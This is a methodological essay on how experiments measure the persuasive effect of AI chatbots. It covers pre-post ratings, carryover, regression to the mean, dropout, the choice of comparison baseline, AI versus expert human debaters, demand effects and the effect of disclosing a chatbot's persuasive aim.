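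Self-reported change is also a poor substitute for a first rating. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found nearly 200 questions in US polls from 2017 and 2018 that asked people how something had changed their views or behaviour. One pollster asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore, and 29% said "more likely". Hardly anyone supports a candidate because of such allegations. Graham and Coppock argue that these voters were saying they supported Moore anyway. They use the term "response substitution" for when people answer a question about change by reporting their current opinion.

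As an alternative, they propose asking people after the event to rate both their current view and the view they think they would have had without the information. Researchers could ask Nadia, "How would you have rated the 20 mph limit if you had not had this conversation?" The difference between that rating and her current one is her own estimate of the AI's effect.

Graham and Coppock tested both formats against randomised experiments. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, the "more or less likely" format gave an effect with the wrong sign in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the two-rating format in 3. In one study, 87% of a group of 53 Democrats said that a disputed accusation made them less likely to vote for a politician. In another group, who were first asked how likely they were to vote for him, 63% said "less likely".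 The accusation's estimated effect on Democrats in the experiment was 0.02 scale points, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.65.

The two-rating format was wrong in that case too, giving an effect of −0.49 with an interval that excluded zero. Graham and Coppock therefore treat it as a measure of what people believe about their own persuasion, which is worth knowing but differs from the persuasive effect. Researchers who asked only "Did the chatbot change your mind?" could not tell the two apart.

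### When the bias outweighs the precision

A pre-post design reduces the standard error but adds some bias. This is a good trade if it lowers the expected squared error, which is the average squared distance between a design's estimate and the true effect. The expected squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance.

Let T be the true effect, meaning what a post-only study would find on average, and let E be the post-only standard error. A post-only study has no bias, so its expected squared error is E². Suppose asking twice shrinks the effect by 20% and halves the standard error. The bias is then 0.2T, the standard error is 0.5E, and the expected squared error is

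(0.2T)² + (0.5E)² = 0.04T² + 0.25E²

The two designs do equally well when 0.04T² = 0.75E², or T ≈ 4.3E. The post-only estimate is likely to be closer to the truth if the true effect is larger than about 4.3 post-only standard errors, and the pre-post estimate is likely to be closer if the effect is smaller.

The threshold is rough because the 20% shrinkage is uncertain. The low end of its interval, 11.5%, gives a threshold of 7.5 standard errors, and the high end, 28.5%, gives 3.0. If the shrinkage stays at 20% but the standard error falls by 41%, as it did in the information experiments, the threshold drops only to 4.0.

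A simulation by Jordan and colleagues, with a true effect of 0.20 SD, shows the same turning point. With about 400 people, the post-only estimate was off by 0.079 SD on average and the pre-post estimate by 0.052 SD. With about 1,600 people, the average errors were almost identical, at 0.040 and 0.041 SD. Asking twice was better for detecting that an effect exists, succeeding 89% of the time with the smaller sample, compared with 52% for the post-only design. This advantage doesn't depend on the size of the effect, because an estimate that keeps 80% of the effect and half of the standard error is always 1.6 times as many standard errors from zero.

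AI persuasion studies often have large samples and large effects, so many fall on the post-only side of the threshold. The single open conversation that Velez and colleagues tested had an effect of 0.36 SD with a standard error of 0.027. Even if a post-only analysis had doubled that standard error, the effect would still have been 6.7 times the doubled error.

A pre-post study can have a larger typical error than a post-only study, even though its standard error is smaller. Suppose 2,000 people are split into two equal groups, their ratings have an SD of 25 points, and the AI's true effect is 10 points, which is about the size the *Levers* figures imply for a conversation with GPT-4o. A post-only study would have a standard error of 1.12 points, so the effect would be 8.9 standard errors. A pre-post study would give 8 points on average, with a standard error of 0.56, and its typical error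 (the square root of the expected squared error) would be 2.1 points instead of 1.1. Its confidence interval would typically run from about 6.9 to 9.1 and exclude the true value.

Now suppose the researchers use the same numbers of people to compare two sets of instructions for the AI, and one is truly better by 1 point. Asking twice reduces that difference to 0.8 points, but it also reduces the typical error from 1.1 points to 0.6. This makes the pre-post design much better for ranking persuaders, even where it understates how persuasive they all are. If it shrinks every effect by the same proportion, percentage comparisons don't change. A conversation that is 41% more persuasive than a written message would be 41% more persuasive in either design.

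The 20% figure comes from experiments in which people read a sentence or two of information or saw a question reworded, and none of them involved a conversation. Participants in AI studies often explain their view in writing before the chat, which could commit them more firmly to their first answer. They also spend several minutes on arguments aimed at their own reasons, which could make them more comfortable changing that answer. Adding 25% to every published AI effect to undo the supposed shrinkage would therefore be a mistake.

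A direct test would ask only a random half of participants the first question and compare the effects. The Belief-First Rating arm of *Just the Facts* varied when people gave their first rating, so it doesn't show what would have happened without one. Some studies can't drop the question, because they use the answer to decide who takes part or which side the AI argues. Studies that can drop it may recover some precision by adjusting for other predictors. For example, adjusting for a related attitude that correlates at 0.5 with the final rating would cut the standard error by 13%.

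### One participant, several persuaders

Researchers can save even more money by having each participant meet two persuaders and comparing the ratings they give after each one. The danger is carryover, where the first persuader's effect on a participant is still present when the second one starts.

Suppose people would rate the 20 mph limit at 40 if nobody tried to persuade them. Chatbot A raises ratings by 10 points and chatbot B by 6, so A's true advantage is 4 points. Each participant talks with both in random order, and the effects last and add up.

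| Order | Rating after first conversation | Rating after second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 50 | 56 |
| B, then A | 46 | 56 |

After the first conversation, A leads by 50 − 46 = 4 points, which is its true advantage. After the second, everyone is at 56, so A's lead is zero. Averaging the two comparisons gives 2 points, half the true advantage.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out the general rule:

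pooled estimate = true effect + ½ × (carryover gap)

The carryover gap is the average carryover among people who talked to B first, minus the average among people who talked to A first. Here it is 6 − 10 = −4, so the comparison gives 4 + ½ × (−4) = 2. Carryover doesn't bias the comparison if it is equal in both orders. If the carryover had been 5 points from each chatbot, A would have led by 4 after the second conversation as well.

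Liu and Zhang show that testing for a carryover gap, then pooling the data if the test finds none, usually fails because under ordinary conditions the test for a gap has less power than the test for the effect itself. In one survey experiment by Clifford and colleagues, with a three-point scale, the data had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.20 points but could detect a gap only if it was at least 0.34 points. A study large enough to rule out a troublesome gap would seldom need the extra data from pooling. Testing before pooling also makes confidence intervals misleading. With numbers based on that experiment, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 92% of the time when there was no gap, but only 43% of the time when the gap was 0.19 points.

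Adding participants narrows the interval around the pooled estimate but doesn't remove the bias. Liu and Zhang instead advise researchers to argue from the design that the gap should be small, and to report how large a gap would overturn the conclusion. If the pooled estimate is t standard errors from zero, a gap in the same direction as the estimate removes statistical significance once it reaches 2 × (1 − 1.96/t) times the estimate. When t is 6, the gap would have to be about 1.35 times the estimate.

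In the eight papers they reanalysed, the gap averaged 0.35 times the pooled estimate, ignoring its sign, and the average threshold was 1.17, so most of those conclusions look safe. The gap could be larger in persuasion experiments, because the conversations are meant to have a lasting effect. In the invented example, the gap is twice the pooled estimate but in the opposite direction, so A is the better persuader and the study underestimates its advantage. Changing the topic between conversations should remove much of the carryover, though an irritating first chatbot could still put people off the second. Researchers can also analyse the first conversation alone, which is still an ordinary post-only experiment.

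### Ratings during the conversation

Two ratings can't show when a person's view changed. Nadia went from 35 to 50, but she might have climbed steadily or jumped to 60 after the AI's first message and then fallen back to 50. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents PersuasionTrace, a system that repeats the question after every message from the AI. GPT-5 debated statements such as "Social media are making people stupid" with participants, usually for four turns. It argued for the statement if the participant started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

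An algorithm then sorted 84 participants into two groups by the shape of their ratings over time. The 44 people in one group hardly moved, ending an average of 4 points closer to the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted part of the way back and settled an average of 44 points closer. The average for all 84 would be about 23 points, but almost none of them changed by about that much.

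The two groups may not be distinct, because an algorithm set to produce two groups will do so even when people vary smoothly from unmoved to very moved. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping mostly reflects how much people moved overall, and that finer differences in timing would need more data. The early jump followed by a partial retreat is the more interesting result, since a study with only a final rating would miss it. It could mean that the first arguments are the strongest, or that people overreact and then reconsider. A large first jump may also include some regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be followed by less extreme ones.

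A jump in opinion after a particular message does not show that the content of the message caused it. The AI chooses its words in response to the participant, so stubborn people and open-minded people receive different messages. In one group of 32 participants, appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion. The appeals may have put people off, or the AI may have used them when its other arguments were failing. Researchers would have to assign the type of message at random to separate these explanations.

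Repeated ratings add to the concerns about asking twice. A participant in a four-turn conversation answers the same question six times, and Moore and colleagues warn that this may alter behaviour and encourage people to settle on a stable answer. The repeated questions could be part of the reason ratings level off in later turns. Researchers could check by asking some participants, chosen at random, for only the first and last ratings and comparing their final ratings with those of the other participants.

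Researchers can also use turn-by-turn ratings to test AI models that stand in for human participants. A simulated participant should change its ratings during the conversation as people do, as well as end at a plausible number. Moore and colleagues built one that keeps explicit probabilities for a set of related beliefs and updates them after each message. An AI judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary language model playing a participant.

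They then had six persuaders argue with each kind of simulated participant. Five were leading AI models, and the sixth only repeated that the statement was true or false. The sixth came second when the participant was an ordinary language model, and last when the participant was the version with explicit beliefs.

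## What the change is compared with

A change in one group's ratings isn't enough to show an effect, because ratings can change without any persuasion. In Nadia's study, the control group's ratings rose by 2 points even though the group heard no arguments about speed limits.

A drift of 2 points is easy to overlook. It can be much larger when researchers choose participants by their first ratings.

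### Why high ratings fall by themselves

Suppose each of a town's 320 adults has a usual rating of the 20 mph limit. It is 90 for 20 people, 70 for 80 people, 50 for 120, 30 for 80 and 10 for 20. On any given day, half the people at each level answer 10 points above their usual rating and the other half 10 points below. Researchers admit to the study only people whose first rating is 80 or higher, and ask them again a week later without trying to persuade anyone.

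| Usual rating | People admitted | First rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 90 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| 70 | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| Mean of all 60 | | 83.3 | 76.7 |

The average falls by 6.7 points although nobody's view has changed. Of the 50 people who answered 80, 40 were having a high day and only 10 a low one, because a usual rating of 70 is more common in this town than a usual rating of 90. A week later their high and low days balance out. This is regression to the mean, and its expected size is

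expected fall = (1 − r) × (first mean of the people admitted − first mean of everyone)

where r is the correlation between two ratings when nobody persuades anyone. The formula holds if both ratings have the same spread and a straight line predicts one from the other. In the town, r is 0.8 and everyone's mean is 50, so the expected fall is 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7 points. A chatbot that persuaded nobody would appear to have lowered support by that much.

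Regression to the mean can also look like persuasion in a study with no entry requirement, if the AI always argues against a person's first answer. In the second of Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, chatbots argued for a policy with its opponents and against it with its supporters, so regression to the mean would move both groups toward the AI's side. A comparison group with the same starting views corrects for this, and the experiment had one.

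### A conversation about something else

Conspiracy studies usually admit only believers, so they need a control group. In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 903 believers to one of three conditions. Some had the usual three-round dialogue, with GPT-5.2. Others read a single message the same model wrote in response to their reasons for believing. The rest had a control conversation about pets, firefighters or the American medical system.

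| | People | Belief before | Belief after | Mean fall | Fall beyond control (95% interval) | Began above 50, ended below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 336 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 13.2 (10.4 to 16.0) | 23.1% |
| Single message | 364 | 80.8 | 69.1 | 11.8 | 10.3 (7.8 to 12.9) | 16.8% |
| Control conversation | 203 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 1.4 | – | 1.5% |

The control group met the same entry requirement, answered the same question twice and chatted with an AI in a similar format. Subtracting the control group's change in ratings removes the effects of these shared steps. A control topic could also affect ratings. For example, recalling a bad hospital stay might strengthen someone's belief in a plot by drug companies. Using three topics makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

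The control group's fall was small because the entry requirement removed few people. Participants rated a theory they had chosen themselves, so most ratings were high, and only 126 of 1,167 people were below the cutoff of 50. If those 126 averaged 25, the mean for everyone was about 75. With an r of 0.8, the formula predicts a fall of 1.2 points, close to the 1.4 in the table. The fall should be larger in a study that asks the general public to rate a fixed statement and keeps only the people who believe it most firmly.

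A small drift matters when the measured change is also small. In Study 1, people whose AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered their ratings by 3.8 points. If their ratings drifted as much as the control group's did in Study 2, more than a third of that fall was not due to persuasion.

Comparing the two studies with each other is riskier, because participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue in Study 2 and by 10.9 in Study 1, which used the older GPT-4. The newer model may be more persuasive, but the difference could also arise because Study 2 balanced Democrats and Republicans and used different instructions for identifying and summarising people's theories.

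### Who is missing from the comparison

Random assignment produces similar groups, but they may not stay similar if people leave. Suppose an AI changes no one's views. In each group of 100, 80 people would end with a score of 50 and 20 opponents with a score of 20, so both groups would average 44. If the AI irritates the 20 opponents in its group so much that they quit, the remaining 80 average 50. The study would then find a 6-point effect that doesn't exist.

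In Study 2, 5.1% of the dialogue group dropped out (18 of 354 people), compared with 0.8% of the single-message group (3 of 367) and 2.4% of the control group (5 of 208). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = .002). Eight of the 26 dropouts had a failed connection and never received a message from the AI, so irritation wasn't always the reason.

Costello and colleagues tested how much the dropouts mattered by counting all 26 as unmoved, with a second rating equal to their first. The dialogue's effect shrank from 13.2 points to 12.5, and the single message's effect stayed at 10.3. That assumption is cautious, but in the worst case everyone who left the dialogue would have gone up to 100 and everyone who left the control conversation would have gone down to 0. If these dropouts had started at their group's average, the dialogue would still be ahead by about 9.5 points.

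The difference between the dialogue and the message is less certain. The dialogue lowered belief by 2.9 points more than the message did, with an interval from −0.4 to 6.1. Counting dropouts as having no change in belief reduces the difference to 2.2 points.

People given longer treatments aren't always the most likely to drop out. In the four-group trial described in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), final answers were missing for 5.6% of the people who talked with a chatbot, 7.3% of those who read a single AI message, 4.1% of those who read expert material and 2.0% of those who got no message.

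Another check, called Lee bounds, doesn't require guessing how the dropouts would have answered. Suppose 97 of 100 people remain in the AI group and 95 of 100 in the human group. Researchers remove two people from the AI group to even out the losses. Removing the two with the highest final ratings gives the lowest estimate of the AI's lead, and removing the two with the lowest ratings gives the highest estimate. The method assumes that meeting a human instead of an AI may make some people drop out but never makes anyone stay who would have left the AI group. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to check that dropout didn't explain AI's lead over expert humans.

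Excluding participants based on answers they gave before random assignment changes whom the result applies to, but can't systematically favour one group. In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, participants gave all their screening answers before assignment. The researchers excluded 88 people who said the AI had summarised their belief inaccurately. They hadn't preregistered that exclusion, but it couldn't systematically favour one group because those people hadn't been assigned yet.

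Study 1 assigned people to groups before they had named a theory, so 1,828 people left after assignment because they turned out not to have one. This is mostly harmless, since nearly all the groups had identical experiences up to that point. The exceptions were two groups in which the researchers changed how they measured the first belief. Rating a different sentence, or rating it at a different moment, could change who reached the cutoff of 50.

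Excluding participants based on something the treatment can influence is a serious problem. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots, but analysed only those who had at least six exchanges. Sceptics might quit a dull chatbot before the sixth exchange, making it look persuasive among the people who stayed. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin similarly criticises experiments on chatbots and loneliness for dropping participants based on their answers to questions asked after the treatment.

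### Six baselines, six questions

The same dialogues in Study 2 had an effect of 13.2 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and 2.9 points compared with a tailored message. Researchers use other baselines too, and each comparison measures something different.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No message | How far does the AI move people who would otherwise meet no persuasion? |
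| Unrelated chat | What do the AI's arguments add to the experience of chatting with an AI? |
| Fixed text | What does a conversation add to reading? |
| Campaign advertisement | Does a chatbot persuade people more than the usual campaign material? |
| Human persuader | Does an AI do this job better than a person? |
| Another model | Which AI is more persuasive? |

Comparisons with advertisements have changed quickly. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the same policy. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. A second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet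 with real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The advertisements were more persuasive by 0.06 points (standard error 0.025), but the difference disappeared when the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no.

In the first of the 2026 experiments, newer chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker, because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers moved those participants into the placebo group, which is reasonable since they had seen no arguments, and used the 2025 estimate of the advertisement's effect instead.

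The advertisement's effect, taken from the earlier study, was 9.7 percentage points. Because the two studies' samples differed slightly, the researchers reweighted the earlier sample to resemble the later one, which lowered the estimate to 5.9 points. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, which is 3.9 points larger than the original estimate and 7.7 points larger than the adjusted one. The later study had no group that watched the advertisement, which would have allowed the researchers to measure the difference directly.

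Chen and colleagues attribute the change since 2025 to more capable models. That may be right, but the amount the chatbots wrote and the instructions they were given also changed. The chatbots in the first 2026 experiment wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2025 instructions emphasised listening, rapport and simple language, while the 2026 instructions were either just to persuade or to rely on information.

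The instructions can reverse a ranking of models. In the second 2026 experiment, with 6,157 people, each of four models received both kinds of instruction. The table shows each model's effect under each kind, in percentage points, averaged over two issues and both sides of each.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
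| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 came first with the plain instruction and last with the other. With the two instructions combined, Claude was first at 18.7 and Grok last at 11.8, and the researchers describe this ranking as stable. The standard errors in the table range from 2.3 to 5.4 points, partly because effects varied between issues, so small gaps mean little. But GPT-5 dropped by more than nine points from one instruction to the other, so each number is best read as a result for a model with a particular instruction.

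### AI against expert persuaders

A 30-second video can't answer questions, so it is an easy human baseline for a chatbot to beat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., June 2026) used a much harder one. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and three measured political attitudes.

Participants rated a UK policy and then had a live text chat with an AI or a human, without knowing which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI was instructed to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in the *Levers* study. The humans ranged from ordinary survey takers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

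| Human persuaders | Effect compared with unrelated chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey takers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The table suggests that skill and preparation help, and that AI was much more persuasive than any of the human groups. If the study had compared AI only with ordinary survey takers, as much earlier work did, AI's lead would have looked almost twice as large as it did against the debaters.

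The averages could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates was higher than AI's. The method pulls each estimate toward the average for that person's group, which makes outliers harder to find. Without that adjustment, three people were above AI by enough to pass a conventional significance test, fewer than the roughly 16 who would pass by chance if everyone were exactly as good as AI.

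The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and learn how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

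Slowing the AI down made more difference. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. For some participants, the researchers added delays to the AI's replies and told it to write about as much as a debater. Models follow word limits only loosely, so they reset the target each day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

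E is the average length they want, p is the share of the planned sample they have collected, and M is the AI's average length so far. If E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 57 over the first half of the sample, the next target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words.

The slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message. It was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one. AI's lead over the best humans therefore seems to come from how much it can write and how fast, but the restriction changed both at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The slowed AI still moved people by nearly 10 points compared with the unrelated chat.

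The tie also slightly overstates how well the AI did. Its restricted conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. Multiplying turns by words per message gives roughly 350 words per conversation from the AI and 280 from the debaters, so the debaters achieved the same effect with less text.

In Study 1 of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told the AI to be brief, which cut its text from 1,226 words per conversation to 588. Belief fell by an estimated 2.7 points more than with the usual instructions (interval −1.5 to 6.9), which seems to contradict the idea that volume matters. But the brief AI still made two thirds as many factual claims as it did with the usual instructions, whereas slowing the AI in the other study cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The two results are consistent if claims matter more than words, though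 one study concerned conspiracy theories and the other political opinions.

These results apply to strangers typing in a chat window. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Both rules kept AI-generated text out of the human groups, but a real campaigner could paste in prepared answers. A canvasser at the door or a friend would be a different baseline.

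### Why an earlier review found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons between AI and humans, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 SD in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Because this measures only the difference between AI and humans, both could be highly persuasive.

The review's search ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven comparisons used a single written message, where a model has little chance to benefit from writing quickly. Two came from the 2025 experiments in which Claude roughly matched the videos and advertisements.

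Assuming answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, which is plausible, AI's leads of 4.1 to 8.2 points over the human groups are 0.16 to 0.33 SD. These leads are above the review's whole interval. They can still be consistent with the review, because the interval describes the average of its 12 comparisons and individual results can lie well outside it. About 76% of the variation among the 12 results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

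The review looked for the source of those differences, but no single factor stood out when tested alone. With model, format and topic in one equation, conversations had a relative advantage of 0.49 SD over single messages. The review warns that an equation with five such terms and only 12 data points can fit almost anything. The later experiments add a direct test, in which the same debaters faced an unrestricted AI and then performed as well as a slowed one. An average over old models and short messages can't predict the result of that test.

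### What people would have met instead

Comparing an AI with a human baseline still doesn't show whether a persuasive AI leaves people better or worse off. Tappin, a co-author of several of the studies above, argues that this depends on what people would have been doing otherwise. He points out that a drug can look helpful compared with a placebo but useless compared with the existing treatment. He also cites a trial of a therapy chatbot in which the control group was on a waiting list. Waiting can itself make people feel worse, which would make the chatbot look better.

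Suppose that, compared with no persuasion, Nadia's AI raises support for the lower limit by 10 points, a leaflet by 4 and a visit from a neighbour by 12. Of 100 people who talk with the AI, 50 would otherwise have met no persuasion, 30 would have read the leaflet and 20 would have talked to the neighbour. The alternatives would have raised support by an average of

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.6 points

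so switching to the AI adds 6.4 points, not 10. For the 20 people who would have talked to the neighbour, it lowers support by 2 points. The calculation assumes that the AI replaces these things. If people talk with the AI and read the leaflet too, a different experiment is needed.

Tappin adds that many people will watch a short advertisement but few will spend ten minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. If an advertisement moves its viewers by 2 points and half of a town watches it, the town's average moves by 1 point. A chatbot that moves its users by 10 points but attracts only 5% of the town moves the average by half a point. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of getting people's attention. They also judged that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

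The choice of baseline also has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and cause significant harm. Tappin found no definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. The comparison could be with no AI, a different version of the same AI, or whatever else the person would have read.

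Researchers can't use better control conversations to find out which of the six baselines is closest to ordinary life, because that depends on people's habits outside the experiment. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments that pay people to stop using a service. Researchers could find out by asking people to give up their chatbot for a few weeks and recording what they do instead.

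## Whether participants report what they really think

Nadia's rating of the 20 mph limit went from 35 to 50, but a rating is what she chose to report, which may differ from what she thinks. Suppose the AI moved her opinion to 42, and she added 8 points because she thought the researchers wanted to see a change. Those 8 points are a demand effect, and researchers can't distinguish them from persuasion in the data.

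### Three steps to a demand effect

For this to happen, Nadia has to guess what the researchers expect, want to help them, and know which answer would help. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) argue in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* that people in online surveys often don't meet one of these conditions. Some never guess the aim, some don't care about it, and some deliberately do the opposite of what the researchers expect.

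Participants in an ordinary survey experiment have trouble guessing its hypothesis, because each person sees only one version of the material, mixed in with other questions. When Mummolo and Peterson showed people a list of six or seven possible hypotheses after an experiment, only 33% of those who had received no hint picked the right one.

Nadia can more easily guess what the study is about and which way the AI is meant to move her opinion, because she sees the same question before and after a one-sided chat. In the disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, participants who got no disclosure still scored about 4.6 out of 7 on a scale of how aware they were that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

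A control conversation doesn't remove the effect of participants' wish to please. People who chatted about cats have heard no arguments, so they don't know which answer would please anyone. If the AI's arguments raise ratings by 7 points and the wish to please adds 3, the treatment group rises by 10 and the control group by 0. The difference between the groups is then 10 points, although the arguments changed ratings by only 7.

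There is some indirect evidence that asking participants their opinion both before and after does not inflate effects much. If it mainly encouraged people to please the researchers, effects should be larger in these pre-post designs than in designs that ask only afterward, but Jordan and colleagues found them smaller, at least in surveys without a conversation.

### Telling people the hypothesis

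A more direct test is to make the guessing unnecessary. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, and told a random subset what they expected to find. They then calculated

change due to demand = (effect among people who know the hypothesis) − (effect among people who don't)

The researchers hinted at their hypothesis to some participants and stated it explicitly to others. In one version, they told some people that they expected a positive effect and others that they expected a negative one. None of this reliably moved the results toward the hypothesis participants were given.

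They then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus enlarged one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. It had no detectable effect in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. So at least some participants can produce a demand effect, but they don't seem to do so without a bonus.

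*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, reports an objection from Sood, who thinks the effects stayed the same only because participants weren't paying attention. The objection has some force. In one experiment, telling participants the hypothesis raised the share who could identify it by only 19 percentage points. Even if the effect among those additional people had grown by 20 points because they wanted to be helpful, the overall effect would have grown by less than 4 points.

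Mummolo and Peterson also looked at people who had guessed the hypothesis of an earlier experiment in the same survey. The effect of the next experiment was 6 points larger among them than among others, with a standard error of 4. They calculate that if this estimate is accurate and the whole difference is due to demand, demand would inflate a typical effect by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. That would matter a great deal for a 3-point effect but much less for the 10-point effects common in AI persuasion studies.

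Other research is less reassuring. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which participants were told what the researchers expected. On average, answers moved toward the hypothesis by 0.21 SD, or about 5 points if the SD is 25. The effects varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a shift anywhere from 0.46 SD away from the hypothesis to 0.89 SD toward it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) pushed participants in both directions on 11 classic tasks and estimated bounds on demand effects that averaged 0.13 SD.

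Judging by these averages, demand is unlikely to explain most of a 10-point effect. It could still do so in a particular study, and none of this research involved a chatbot arguing with people for several minutes.

### Announcing that the AI will persuade

Researchers in several AI persuasion studies have told participants the AI's aim. In the Overt arm of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told 132 conspiracy believers beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the baseline group.

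Orchinik and Rand tested their warning in two US studies. The warning was that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and may present information "in a biased or selective way". In one study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The outcome measure was the average of four ratings and a choice about which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation. In the other study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side the AI would take.

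Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot from "a campaign promoting this policy". One group got no disclosure, and a second saw a label saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw that label plus a card that began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and then quoted the chatbot's instructions. The card also said that the chatbot was instructed not to mention its goal.

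Support rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the full card. Among people who never saw the label, 98% still knew they had been talking with an AI, which is probably why the label had no effect.

| What people learned before the chat | Topic | Reduction in the change, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI will try to change your mind | Conspiracy theories | 1.8 (−2.5 to 6.1) |
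| AI can be biased and manipulative | Housing policy | 1.8 (0.7 to 2.9) |
| AI can be biased and manipulative | 15 political topics | 3.2 (−0.04 to 6.5) |
| The same, plus the side this AI will take | 15 political topics | 3.5 (0.1 to 6.9) |
| This AI's aim, instructions and secrecy | 60 UK policies | 6.8 (4.4 to 9.3) |

The bottom row compares the full card with the label alone, and the other rows each compare people who got the information with people who didn't.

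### Why the results disagree

Costello and colleagues conclude that announcing the AI's aim did not detectably weaken its effect, while the other two teams report that disclosure cut the effect by about half. These conclusions differ partly because of the units used. The reduction was almost the same, about 1.8 points, in the Overt arm of the conspiracy study and in the housing study. In the conspiracy study, that is 16% of the baseline change. Orchinik and Rand's pooled estimate is a 48% reduction, and if that figure holds for the housing study, participants who received no warning moved by only about 3.8 points.

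Chance could explain much of the remaining difference. The interval for the Overt arm runs from a 56% smaller effect to a 23% larger one, and the gap between its 16% reduction and the 48% reduction from the warnings is only roughly 1.5 standard errors. Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 97% that the Overt arm kept at least half of the baseline effect, so a reduction much larger than half is unlikely. A reduction of about 40% would be consistent with all three papers.

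There may still be a real difference. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings might work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes, where both sides usually have reasonable arguments. The AI's reliance on facts doesn't seem enough to explain the difference, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also instructed their chatbot to argue from facts and evidence, and disclosure still halved its effect.

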